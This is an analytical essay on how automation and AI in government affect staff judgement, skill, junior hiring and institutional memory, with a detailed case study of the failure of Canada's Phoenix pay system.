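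Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, described in 2002 how agencies in the Netherlands had automated student grants and traffic fines. Officials had once assessed each case, but computers came to make nearly all the decisions, and the remaining staff mainly designed the systems, answered questions from the public or dealt with objections. The discretion had passed to the people who turned the law into software. Those designers may know the rules better than any caseworker did, but they don't meet the claimants. The staff who deal with objections see few undisputed cases, so they may never learn what an ordinary case looks like.

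From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks formally made the final decision and could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights organisation, found that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Clerks had little time for each person, and some feared having to justify a change to their supervisors. The figure could mean that clerks had stopped using their own judgement, that they disagreed quite often but kept quiet, or that they thought the profile was usually right.

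Judges in Kentucky were harder to influence. A 2011 state law required them to consider a computed risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that they changed how they set bail at first, then gradually returned to their old habits. Those habits may not have been good, but several years of using the software did not remove them. Judges have far more independence than clerks in a job centre, and they continued to decide every case themselves.

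Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about possible child abuse and decide which to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a risk score computed from public records. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores, which made it possible to test the staff's judgement when the software was wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova examined these cases in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The score influenced the staff, but they were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

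The staff also continued to use their own judgement. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied four years of these decisions and found that following the score mechanically would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation. The staff departed from the score often enough to reduce the gap to 9%. This shows that they were not simply following the score, though a smaller gap doesn't prove that their individual decisions were more accurate.

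The Los Angeles caseworkers who often deferred to a wrong chatbot in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment were working with rules that few of them knew well. The Allegheny staff did the same kind of work every day and had information that the score left out, such as what the caller had just told them. An official who reads only the AI's summary and the documents it summarizes has no such extra information. Having information the AI lacks may matter more for her ability to oversee it than her years in the job.

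None of these field studies tested whether officials still knew the rules after years of working with the software. How often officials override the software doesn't show how skilled they are, because a clerk may know when a profile should be changed and still never change it, and a judge who often departs from the score may do so for bad reasons. To measure skill decay, researchers would have to give officials old cases with known outcomes, hide the software's answer, and repeat the test some years later.

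### Who finds out about mistakes

A pilot who strays from the approach path sees it on the instruments within seconds. A doctor doing a colonoscopy gets slower and less complete feedback. The laboratory will tell her whether a growth she removed was an adenoma, but she may not learn for years, if ever, about one she missed. Similarly, a caseworker may hear about refusals that claimants appeal, but probably not about a couple who pretended to separate and are still receiving benefits.

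The Polish researchers could detect a possible decline without identifying any individual missed growth. If similar patients come to a centre from one season to the next, about the same share of them should have adenomas, so a falling detection rate suggests that doctors are missing some. This inference depends on the patients being similar, so the change in patients and the suspended screening programme make the result hard to interpret.

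A benefits agency could use the same method and avoid part of that problem. Caseworkers could regularly decide a random sample of claims without the AI's draft, and the agency could record how often they find a serious error or a good reason to investigate. It would need about 800 claims in each period to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. A national agency could set aside that many, but a small specialist team might not decide that many in a year. The method would also be far too imprecise to judge individual caseworkers.

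The agency would also need someone to confirm what the caseworkers found. A laboratory checks each suspected adenoma, but without a similar check, a caseworker could raise her detection rate by flagging more claims, including honest ones. Experienced colleagues would have to review the flagged claims without knowing who had flagged them. The agency would have to start measuring detection rates before it introduced the AI. The Polish comparison was possible only because the centres had records of what their doctors found before they used AI.

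## What staffing records show about recruitment, turnover and lost memory

The pilots, doctors and caseworkers in these studies already had jobs. AI could also keep people from gaining skill in the first place, if employers stop hiring those who would have become their experienced staff in ten years. Payroll and employment records can show whether this has begun, although most cover companies or whole economies rather than government specifically.

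### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed figures come from ADP, an American company that runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed group of ADP's client firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest, compared with a shortfall of 15% a year earlier.

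Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms pushed them out. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Juniors who already had jobs mostly kept them, along with whatever practice those jobs still offered.

Employment of young people fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young people's employment fell in occupations that depend on knowledge people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. To an outsider, deciding ordinary benefit claims looks like that kind of work, because the rules are in a manual.

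It is less clear that AI caused the gap. Without adjustments, employment of young people grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference shrinks to 9 points after adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs, and to 8 after also adjusting for interest rates and working from home. The margin of error for the 8-point difference includes zero. Exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, so a slump in demand for graduates could produce much the same gap. But if AI is best at the work that graduates do, adjusting for graduates also removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. They also note that some of the trends had diverged before ChatGPT was released and that national surveys show a smaller gap.

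Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) instead compared firms, using the résumés of 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter once it advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. Junior employment at adopters then fell sharply relative to other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. Slower hiring was again the cause. But a firm that advertises such a post may also be reorganising for other reasons, and could have cut junior hiring anyway.

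HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a rival explanation from the economists Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who analysed 243 million records of new hires in four English-speaking countries. Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. When the economists separated the two factors, working from home still predicted the fall in junior hiring, and the effect of AI largely disappeared. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their measure of home working to the payroll data, the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15.

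The remote-work explanation may also involve apprenticeship. A novice working from home has no older colleague at the next desk, so an employer may reasonably expect her to be harder to train. If that is why firms hire fewer juniors, an agency would gain more from putting recruits and experienced staff in the same room than from restricting AI.

In France, *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the central bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in hiring. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. Young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively. An employer that used to hire 100 young people a year for the most exposed jobs and lose 100 would now hire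 72 and lose 77, so the number in post would fall by only five a year. This may be why the study found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Young people who stay longer also get further in their training.

Swedish researchers had registers of the entire workforce, including public employees. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that, within the same employer, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 6.5% in occupations exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones, about a third of the American gap. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the Swedish data end a year earlier, in June 2025, and comparing jobs within one employer removes differences between growing and shrinking employers. The researchers attributed most of the overall fall in Swedish job advertisements to a weak economy.

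The Canadian evidence is weaker still. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a January 2026 Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian businesses were hiring less in both exposed and unexposed jobs, and that almost 90% of firms that had adopted AI reported no change in staff numbers. A later Statistics Canada study did not find much of a role for AI either, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

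Researchers at the Bank of Canada looked at unemployed people instead and found that those from highly exposed occupations had more trouble finding work. The gap in job-finding rates between the highest and lowest levels of exposure averaged 2.2 percentage points from 2015 to 2019 and reached 13.9 points in 2025, The Logic reported. The rates of losing or leaving a job were almost the same. Both institutions may be right, because total employment can keep growing while unemployed people find it harder to get hired. The researchers described their result as an early signal and did not attribute it to AI alone.

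A junior vacancy doesn't always go to a novice, either. Catrinescu cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that in May 2026 there were 7.5% fewer American advertisements for entry-level jobs than a year before, and 14.7% more for senior ones. People with more than ten years' experience sent 30% of the applications for entry-level jobs. An employer that hires one of them fills a junior post without training a novice. But a survey in the spring of 2026 found that American employers planned to take on more graduates than the year before.

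Employers in several countries seem to be hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can help with, and they are doing it by leaving posts unfilled. It is still unclear how much of the decline is due to AI. It is too early to look for a shortage of experienced people, because in the earlier illustration of an agency that halves its intake, the number of experienced officials began to fall only after ten years.

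### Recruits to government

Public employers may behave differently. *Building an AI-ready workforce*, an OECD chapter on social security agencies, notes that research on AI and public-sector staff is limited. It finds little evidence of widespread job losses so far, even in the wider economy. Predictions that AI will replace large numbers of officials are therefore speculative, as is Šucha's expectation that junior posts will go first.

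There are also reasons why social security agencies might not follow private firms. Most of the agencies the OECD interviewed said a person must approve any result or decision. They find it harder than companies do to move staff around, and many are already short of people. An agency with fifty empty posts could use AI to clear its backlog without dismissing anyone. But if it then left the posts empty, fifty people who might have learned the work would never start, and redundancy statistics would not record the loss.

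The OECD's chapter describes an AI tool built by ITSV, which supplies computer systems to Austria's social security institutions. The tool automated the simplest routine claims, which left caseworkers with mostly complex cases, and they felt that their work had become harder. The OECD presents this as a change in the skills staff need and says it may have partly offset the tool's benefits. But recruits would normally have learned on the simple claims, so an agency in this position could hire as many recruits as before and still train them worse.

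To tell whether novices are still getting practice, an agency needs more than a count of junior posts. It also needs to know how many ordinary cases a recruit decides in her first year, and how many of those she decides before seeing an AI system's answer. Case-management software usually records who decided what, so the first figure should be easy to produce, but the second might require a small change to the software.

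The agencies in the OECD's study were not close to collecting anything like this, and none had analysed its skill needs for AI in a structured way. Latvia's school of public administration, which trains almost 63,000 civil servants, is piloting a framework with four levels of AI skill, from knowing what AI is to writing good prompts and evaluating the output critically. This would help an agency find out who can use AI, but not who could decide a claim without it. Someone may have the first ability and lack the second, like the consultants who produced good code they could not explain.

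Governments also cut their junior intake for reasons unrelated to AI. In early 2025 the US federal government dismissed nearly 25,000 probationary employees. Most were recent hires, and probationary employees have fewer protections against dismissal than established staff. Courts temporarily reinstated many of them. Even before the dismissals, fewer than one in ten federal employees was under 30. If a federal agency runs short of experienced staff in the late 2030s, it will be hard to say how much AI contributed.

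The UK Department for Business and Trade linked the two more openly in its "AI-enabled" restructure. *Technology cannot replace trust* (Civil Service World, July 2026) criticised the restructure, arguing that civil service reform "must be done with staff, not to them". The department's own evaluation of Copilot had found no robust evidence that the time saved raised productivity, though AI had improved a good deal by 2026 and the restructure may have relied on better tools. "AI-enabled" can mean that AI now does the work of the posts being cut, that managers hope it will, or that they had to save money and wanted a more attractive reason. We would need the number of posts at each grade before and after the restructure, and some account of who or what now does the work of the lost posts, to tell which is true.

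### What a service loses when people leave

Staff tend to leave offices that are already in trouble, so high turnover in a bad office doesn't show that turnover made it bad. To measure the effect of turnover, researchers need to study departures unrelated to how well the office was doing.

When a new party takes the mayor's office in Brazil, it often replaces head teachers and teachers in the schools that the municipality runs. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022), Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco compared municipalities where the governing party had narrowly lost an election with those where it had narrowly won. Because only a few votes decided the results, the two groups should be alike in almost everything else. After a narrow defeat, municipal schools replaced many more of their staff, and pupils' test scores were 0.05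 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. A drop of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the national ranking down by two or three percentiles.

Local schools that the municipality did not control had no such rise in replacements and no fall in scores, so general disruption in the town after the election is an unlikely explanation. The loss is small for any one child, though it affects every child in the school. It also combines several effects. The new heads may have been worse at the job because a party chose them, or they may have been able but not yet have known the school, and only the second would be a loss of institutional memory.

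Similar evidence comes from central government, though it is old. Abhay Aneja and Guo Xu studied the US Post Office between 1875 and 1901, as a civil service reform gradually spread to more cities. The reform made it harder to replace postal workers after an election, and offices under it made fewer delivery errors. The improvement was greatest in election years, when the reform prevented the most turnover.

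An office can also lose know-how while everyone stays, because skills fade. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (2011), Guy David and Tanguy Brachet separated the effect of skill decay from that of turnover, using ambulance company records that tracked both the experience of current staff and the experience that had left with former colleagues. Turnover accounted for about twice as much of the loss as skill decay did. The balance might be different in an office that uses AI, because a caseworker who approves drafts doesn't get the daily hands-on practice that ambulance crews do.

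Some of the knowledge lost when a person leaves seems to belong to the team. Ann Bartel and colleagues (2014) studied nursing units in a large American hospital system and found that units with more experienced nurses had better patient outcomes. But when an experienced nurse left, the unit's productivity fell by more than the loss of her own experience could explain. It also fell when the unit took in new nurses or used temporary contract nurses, by more than the change in the nurses' average experience and education could explain. These results are probably as close as staffing statistics come to measuring collective tacit knowledge. They suggest that an agency that replaces a caseworker with someone equally experienced from another office would still lose some productivity for a while.

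Other studies have found no harm. In the 1990s, Illinois offered its older teachers an incentive to retire early, and many accepted. Maria Fitzpatrick and Michael Lovenheim (2014) found that pupils' test scores did not fall afterwards and probably rose. Alessandra Fenizia (2022) studied managers who moved between local branches of Italy's social security agency, a setting much closer to a benefits office. A much better manager raised a branch's productivity by about 10%, mainly because older employees retired when the manager arrived and the branch handled its claims with fewer people.

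These results are evidence against the belief that experience is always worth keeping. Some long-serving staff have stopped contributing much, and new ones bring energy and recent training. But Illinois could hire qualified teachers who had trained in universities and other schools, and a benefits agency has no comparable source of recruits. Staff in the Italian branches still had other experienced colleagues to ask, and productivity in routine claims is weak evidence of how a branch would cope if its software failed. The Illinois and Italian studies show that an institution can safely lose many older people while its training pipeline works, but they don't show that it can do so after the pipeline has stopped.

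In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture moved two agencies, one that conducts research and one that funds it, from Washington to Kansas City. Most of the affected staff left instead of moving. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that the research agency had at first produced fewer reports and the funding agency had taken longer to process grants. Within about two years both had largely recovered their size and productivity, but most of their staff were new and had less experience than the people they replaced.

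Two specialised agencies lost most of their people and were working again within two years. This could be good news, or it could mean that output recovered before expertise did. We can't tell from the figures which reading is better, because the auditors had no comparison agencies and a pandemic began a few months after the move. Either way, the agencies could recruit economists and scientists whom universities had already trained.

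Whitehall officials who leave a post mostly move to another one in government. Tom Sasse and Emma Norris of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, estimated in *Moving On* (2019) that high turnover cost the civil service between £36 million and £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost productivity. That is a small sum for an organisation of several hundred thousand people. It doesn't include the cost of policies that fail because nobody in the team remembered the last attempt. That cost would be much harder to estimate and could be far larger.

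### What the files leave out

Less knowledge would be lost when officials leave if they wrote down everything that mattered. In *Institutional Amnesia and Public Policy* (2019), Alastair Stark and Brian Head use the term "institutional amnesia" for the ways in which governments stop remembering or recording useful lessons from the past, including deliberate forgetting. For example, a minister who wants to announce a new scheme may not want to hear that a similar one has already failed.

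Christopher Pollitt, a scholar of public management, asked in the title of a 2009 article whether bureaucracies remember and "post-bureaucratic" organisations forget. The traditional ministry had many faults, but it employed people for decades in a stable hierarchy, and clerks kept its files in order. Governments then tried to become more flexible by reorganising departments more often, moving staff around faster, hiring more people on short contracts and replacing paper registries with computers. Pollitt argued, more from reasoning than from measurement, that each of these changes makes it harder for an organisation to preserve its institutional memory.

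The move to computers helped less than one might think. When Sir Alex Allan reviewed the British government's digital records in 2015, he found that almost all departments had masses of poorly organised material on shared drives. Registry clerks used to decide where a letter belonged, but now each official was supposed to do it, usually between more urgent tasks, and many did not.

The Department for Business and Trade illustrates Pollitt's point about reorganisation. Two weeks after the criticism of its restructure, Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that the government was merging it with the science and technology department. The article also raised questions about where the Government Digital Service would end up. Both organisations were among the three British bodies that had evaluated Copilot. The Department for Business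 and Trade had also tested an AI tool called Redbox between December 2024 and March 2025. The merged department, renamed the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, published the evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), eighteen months after the trial ended.

Someone planning a similar trial in 2030 will find that report online, but may have more trouble finding the person who knows why the team chose those users or which results they didn't trust. Jack Corbett, Dennis Grube and colleagues argue in *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories?* (2018) that institutional memory consists of stories that people keep retelling and revising, rather than a store that is either full or empty. Some of those people work outside the agency, in charities, companies or other departments. On this view, an agency can keep every document and still lose its memory if nobody is left to tell the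 stories, though it can recover some of what it lost by phoning a former official.

Only two people in the benefits office still know that it asks for a second proof of address to prevent a type of fraud. After they retire, a sensible new manager may see the rule as a pointless burden on claimants and abolish it. She might be right if that fraud is no longer possible, but she can't tell without knowing why the rule exists.

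### AI as an archive

AI could help a successor more than any filing system so far. A language model connected to a search tool can look through all of an agency's old emails, memos and case notes, even if the folders are badly named. If she asked why the office requires a second proof of address, it could find a 2009 email about forged tenancy agreements that never mentions "proof of address", and summarise the correspondence around it. An agency could even have it compare each new proposal with the files and point out earlier attempts, as a long-serving colleague would without being asked. Where someone wrote the reasons down, this should be a real improvement on what most successors have now.

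The AI can't find what nobody recorded. Two officials may have settled the matter by phone, or left the real reason out of the memo because a journalist could request it. The files are also full of drafts that someone later overruled, which can look as authoritative as the final decision. Someone who was there would know which was which, but a newcomer or the AI would have to work it out from dates and signatures.

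The answers may also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *Hallucination-Free?*, by Varun Magesh and colleagues, tested commercial AI tools that answer lawyers' questions by searching legal documents. In 2024 these tools gave false information in between 17% and 33% of their answers, sometimes citing a real source that did not support the claim. Current systems are considerably better, but a ministry's shared drive is much messier than a legal database, so the error rate there could be higher or lower. Catching this kind of mistake requires opening the document and understanding it, and a successor who has never done the work may not know that she should.

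An agency can interview departing staff to learn what the files leave out. Companies tried this with an earlier kind of AI. In the 1980s the Campbell Soup Company had engineers question Aldo Cimino, who was nearing retirement and knew better than anyone how to diagnose faults in its large sterilisers. The engineers turned his answers into rules that a computer could follow. The method suited a single kind of machine with a limited number of faults. In most such projects, getting tacit knowledge out of experts was slow and expensive.

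How experts are questioned greatly affects how well they describe their work. Richard Clark and colleagues (2012) had ten experienced trauma surgeons explain how to insert a shunt into an artery in the thigh. Some described the procedure from memory, and others answered structured questions about each decision and the cues behind it. The structured method produced descriptions about 70% more complete and accurate. An AI interviewer could ask such questions for weeks, drawing on the expert's own old cases. It would be much cheaper than a trained human interviewer, and an agency could do this every year instead of in the last month before someone retires.

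Even a very good interview will cover mainly what somebody thinks to ask about. A caseworker who questions a tenancy that began the day before the claim may be able to explain why when she sees the case, and the AI can show her many others. But the next fraud will look different, and if she recognises it, it will be by a resemblance that neither she nor the interviewer could have described beforehand. An interview with one person also captures little of what her team knows together, such as which fraud investigator will listen to a vague suspicion. The agency could interview the whole team, but once they have all left, the notes would describe relationships that no longer exist.

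The best measurement of AI passing on experience comes from a company's customer-support staff. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a tool that had learned from past conversations, including those of the most successful agents, and suggested replies to all agents. Catrinescu cites productivity gains of 14% on average and 34% among the least experienced. When the system went down, agents who had been using it still did better than they had before they got it, apparently because they had learned some of what the best agents knew.

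This is encouraging, and it contradicts the assumption that people learn nothing from work they do with AI. But support agents have some advantages over caseworkers in learning from their work, because customers repeatedly bring the same problems and agents usually find out within minutes whether an answer worked. Agents using the tool also still chose the reply and talked to the customer themselves. Caseworkers might learn less from a tool that drafted the whole decision, as the experiments with programmers and students suggest.

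The company's archive was also up to date, because skilled people were adding to it every day. Catrinescu describes what can happen when such people stop contributing. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 new questions a month on Stack Overflow, a public forum whose answers helped to train the first language models. They posted 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models existed, but it sped up once people could ask an AI system instead and get answers that nobody else could read.

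Officials still have to write some decisions down. But if an AI system drafts the reasons for a refusal, the file will contain the system's reasons, and perhaps nothing about why the caseworker agreed with them. A search tool in 2040 would find that text and present it as institutional memory. An agency could preserve some of its caseworkers' reasoning by having them add a sentence when they correct a draft or hesitate over one, if managers allow time for it.

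An agency could fairly easily test whether an archive of this kind can replace a person, as long as the person is still available. It could have an AI system interview an official who is about to retire and search her files, then give two groups of newcomers the same twenty awkward cases. One group would have the archive, and the other could telephone her. She could mark the answers, or a colleague could do it without knowing which group had written them. The cases should include some that she never mentioned in the interviews.

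## Staff cuts and failed automation in Canada's pay system and Denmark's tax agency

In October 2014 the Canadian government told more than 700 payroll specialists that it would abolish their posts. Phoenix, the software that would take over much of their work, was still sixteen months from launch, and nobody had set up a formal way for them to pass on what they knew. Phoenix was an ordinary payroll program, not AI, but the case is relevant because an employer removed a large part of a profession and then needed it back, while most studies of turnover look at offices that lose a few people at a time. Denmark also cut staff at its tax agency, expecting automation to take over their work.

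### The pay advisers

Phoenix replaced a 40-year-old system that paid about 290,000 federal employees. Collective agreements and other contracts had produced more than 80,000 pay rules, and specialists called pay advisers applied them. If an employee stood in for her manager for three weeks, an adviser made sure she got the extra pay. Advisers also answered employees' questions and corrected mistakes.

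The government was already short of experienced advisers. Goss Gilroy Inc.'s *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, a review the government commissioned in 2017, describes an old system that depended on specialists who kept leaving. A departmental report for 2006–07 had warned that many of them would soon retire. The government would therefore have lost expertise even if it had kept the old system, and replacing it was a reasonable idea.

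In 2009 the Canadian government approved a plan to buy commercial payroll software and adapt it to the federal rules, a job it later gave to IBM. It also approved moving the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a single centre. It put the centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, far from Ottawa, partly to replace jobs the town was losing at a firearms centre. Another 55 departments and agencies would use the new software but keep their own pay advisers, about 800 people in total.

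The government expected to save C$78.1 million a year, starting in the first year of operation. Only C$10.8 million of this came from economies of scale in Miramichi. The rest depended on the new software, for example on having employees and managers enter their own data.

Official counts of the lost posts range from 650 to 1,200, mostly because they measure different things. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), the government abolished about 1,200 adviser posts in the 46 departments and created 460 in Miramichi. That is a net loss of 740, probably the source of Goss Gilroy's "over 700". Subtracting the 90 support staff also added in Miramichi leaves 650, the figure in the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance's *The Pay Problem* (2018). Goss Gilroy and the auditors also differ on the total number of advisers, with Goss Gilroy putting it at 2,500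 when the project began and the auditors at about 2,000 before centralisation. Departures in between may explain some of the gap.

The largest figure is the best guide to how much expertise the 46 departments lost. Jean Goulet, of the Auditor General's office, told the senators that very few of the 1,200 agreed to work in Miramichi. Most of the 460 posts there were therefore not filled by the people who had done the work before.

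### Slower work on the old software

Before the move, each adviser handled an average of 184 employees' pay files. The department in charge, now called Public Services and Procurement Canada, expected this to rise to 200 in Miramichi and to 400 once Phoenix was running. In July 2015, with hiring complete and the old software still in use, the department knew that advisers in Miramichi could handle only about 150. The centre had taken on 92,000 files but had capacity for only about 69,000.

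The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) attributes the shortfall largely to a lack of training and experience. Because Phoenix had not yet started, this is the clearest evidence in the Canadian case that losing experts did damage by itself. But the move also made it harder to deal with the incomplete files that departments often sent, because advisers in Miramichi could no longer ask about them in person. The plan also provided too few advisers, since 460 working at the old rate would have handled only about 85,000 files. The executives in charge of Phoenix still went ahead with the plan to send the centre another 92,000.

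The number of outstanding pay requests had begun to climb before the launch.

| Date | Outstanding requests at the Pay Centre |
|---|---|
| January 2015 (hiring complete) | 41,774 |
| January 2016 (just before Phoenix) | 95,589 |
| April 2016 (all departments on Phoenix) | 206,223 |
| June 2017 | 494,534 |
| January 2018 (peak) | 633,000 |

Part of the early rise simply reflects departments handing over their files. But the advisers were also complaining of excessive workloads before Phoenix arrived.

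Goss Gilroy's consultants heard that a newcomer can need several years to understand federal pay fully. When four senators visited Miramichi in May 2018, advisers told them that a year earlier the centre had cut general training from 18 months to 12, and that training on Phoenix lasted four days. One group had learned to handle simple transactions and then had to work on complex ones. The centre had plenty of real work for novices to learn on but too few experienced people to teach them. Many supervisors were too busy to help, so some advisers managed on their own for weeks.

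### Why the launch went ahead

In the summer of 2015 IBM told the government that it might not be ready for a launch that autumn and proposed July and August 2016 instead. The department had already cancelled its only pilot, in June, because of major defects. The department delayed the launch only to February and April 2016.

The dismissals were one reason the government did not delay the new pay system longer. They took effect on 1 April 2016, and postponing them would have broken terms the unions had negotiated, unless officials at the highest level sought an exception. An IBM executive told the senators that government managers insisted on April because the advisers already had their notices. Carla Qualtrough, the minister responsible by 2018, said of the old system, "We didn't have people to run the system." She may have overstated this. Goulet said the old system kept running until April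 for departments that had not yet moved, and that returning to it might have been possible for a while, but his office had not checked.

So the government had given up much of its ability to do without Phoenix before it knew whether Phoenix worked. It had given little thought to how it would manage without the system. Its contingency plan was finished less than two weeks before the launch, and in all but one of its scenarios, Phoenix would keep operating while staff solved the problem. Gartner, a consulting firm, had recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay and running the old system alongside the new one, but the Phoenix executives did not consider its report before the launch. Running both systems would also have required more advisers while the government was letting them go.

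Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies on 24 February 2016 and in the other 67 on 21 April. In the auditors' sample, 30% of employees had an error in their pay that April, and 51% did a year later. By June 2017 the government owed C$228 million to 51,000 people and had overpaid another 59,000 by C$295 million.

### Bad software and advisers whom nobody asked

Phoenix would probably have failed even if the government had kept every adviser. In 2012 IBM estimated that the system would cost C$274 million to build and implement, but the government had approved C$155 million. The executives removed or postponed more than 100 functions instead of asking for more money. These included the processing of requests for retroactive pay, even though more than half of the government's pay transactions concerned events at least 60 days in the past. The Auditor General's staff checked 111 of the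 functions that Phoenix needed at its launch and found 30 missing. A fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them.

Experienced advisers could not have made up for all of Phoenix's problems. After the launch, the department found that entering some kinds of data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors, so it locked advisers out of parts of the system for about five of every ten working days. Phoenix also could not automatically handle the shift rules for prison officers, nurses and Coast Guard crews. The auditors called the project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". Goss Gilroy put more weight on the government's failure to see how complex the change was. The government should have simplified its pay rules and practices first, because software designed for promotions to be entered in advance will struggle in an organisation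 that reports them two months late.

PIPSC, a union of professional public servants, argues in *Ten years after Phoenix* that the pay system failed because the government cut its internal expertise before the software was ready. The union has an interest in that conclusion, and the software's missing functions would have caused errors even with experienced staff. But the union has a point about the recovery, because every gap in the software created work that somebody had to do by hand, and the people who could have done it fastest had gone.

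The causes also overlap, because advisers knew things that would have improved the software. The project team did not draw on the departments' long experience of complex pay, and it never completed the final testing by advisers. Goss Gilroy heard that some executives dismissed concerns by describing the project as "replacing a giant calculator", and that few people except the advisers understood how complicated the daily work was. Most of the advisers were still there while IBM was building the system, so the problem was not lost expertise but that the managers who decided how many advisers to keep did not know what they did.

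I think missing functions and poor management explain most of the wrong payments. The cuts explain part of the backlog before the launch, much of the pressure to launch on time, and some of the delay in recovering.

### Statistics Canada kept its advisers

The 55 departments and agencies that kept their own advisers offer a rough test of this, because they had to use the same software. Officials from one of them, Statistics Canada, told the Senate committee that 20% of its 7,500 employees had experienced a pay problem and that the number was falling. They partly credited adviser teams in six regional offices who knew payroll in depth. Correctional Service Canada, which runs the federal prisons, had laid off all its pay staff just as the work moved to Miramichi. More than 12,000 of its 18,000 employees had an open file at the Pay Centre, and Phoenix had paid over two thirds of the agency's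 staff incorrectly.

Prison staff were also much harder to pay, because more than 7,000 prison officers work shifts, which Phoenix handled badly, while Statistics Canada has mostly office staff. But shifts can't easily explain the whole gap. Even if all of those officers had open files, so did more than two in five of the roughly 11,000 other employees. This is only a rough check, because not every open file meant a wrong payment and some of the other employees probably worked shifts too.

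Statistics Canada also benefited from paying its temporary 2016 census staff through its existing system instead of Phoenix. This kept a large batch of short contracts, each with a start and an end to process, out of the new software. The 46 departments had lost this option because they could no longer run their old system.

Keeping advisers did not solve everything. The Auditor General's 2017 audit examined pay processing in seven departments, including two that did not use the Pay Centre, and found that all seven had serious difficulty getting accurate information into Phoenix on time. A payroll that causes problems for one employee in five would also be unacceptable in most organisations. Automation did not work well at Statistics Canada either, but its case shows that an agency that keeps its experts can suffer less when the automation is bad.

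The Pay Centre later moved some way back towards the old arrangement. It had organised its advisers by type of transaction, so that one of them might handle only parental leave, for any department. On its staff's recommendation, it tried teams that each served particular departments and got to know their pay problems and their human resources staff. In the pilot, 25 advisers served 10,000 employees, or 400 each, which was the workload originally planned for Phoenix. The senators' account doesn't include an error rate for the pilot. The centre decided to extend the method to all 46 departments. Nobody had expected the loss of these relationships to be a drawback of centralising, but the advisers apparently missed them.

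### The cost and the replacement

By mid-2018 the government had hired almost 1,000 people to deal with the problems. Michael Ferguson, then Auditor General, told a parliamentary committee that the government had to hire back the pay advisers "and in fact more", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The senators put the unplanned cost at about C$2.2 billion. PIPSC now puts spending on Phoenix's failures since 2017 at nearly C$5 billion, more than 60 years of the promised savings. The Parliamentary Budget Officer (2019) found that those savings never came, at least in labour costs. The Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25* still includes C$146.1 million, nearly twice the annual savings the government had hoped for, for extra pay work that Phoenix made necessary, such as additional advisers.

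In 2018 the senators calculated that, at the pace of the previous months, the centre would clear its queue in a little over five years. More than seven years later, at the end of September 2025, 233,653 transactions were still overdue, and two thirds of them were more than a year old. The 2025 figures come from *Modernizing the Pay System*, the Auditor General of Canada's March 2026 audit of the project to replace Phoenix with a commercial system called Dayforce. The audit is fairly positive about how the government is managing the project, but the preliminary cost estimate is already more than C$4.2 billion, not counting what departments will have to spend on the move.

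The government has still not simplified its pay rules much. Because it had not reached agreement with the unions, it asked the supplier to build additions to Dayforce that can process the existing rules, at a cost of almost C$4 million a year. In January 2026 it also brought forward the deadline for moving all departments by three years, to March 2031, because it wants to avoid the expense of running two systems for long. The auditors warn that the shorter timetable leaves less time to test the software, clear the backlog and train staff, all of which went wrong in 2016.

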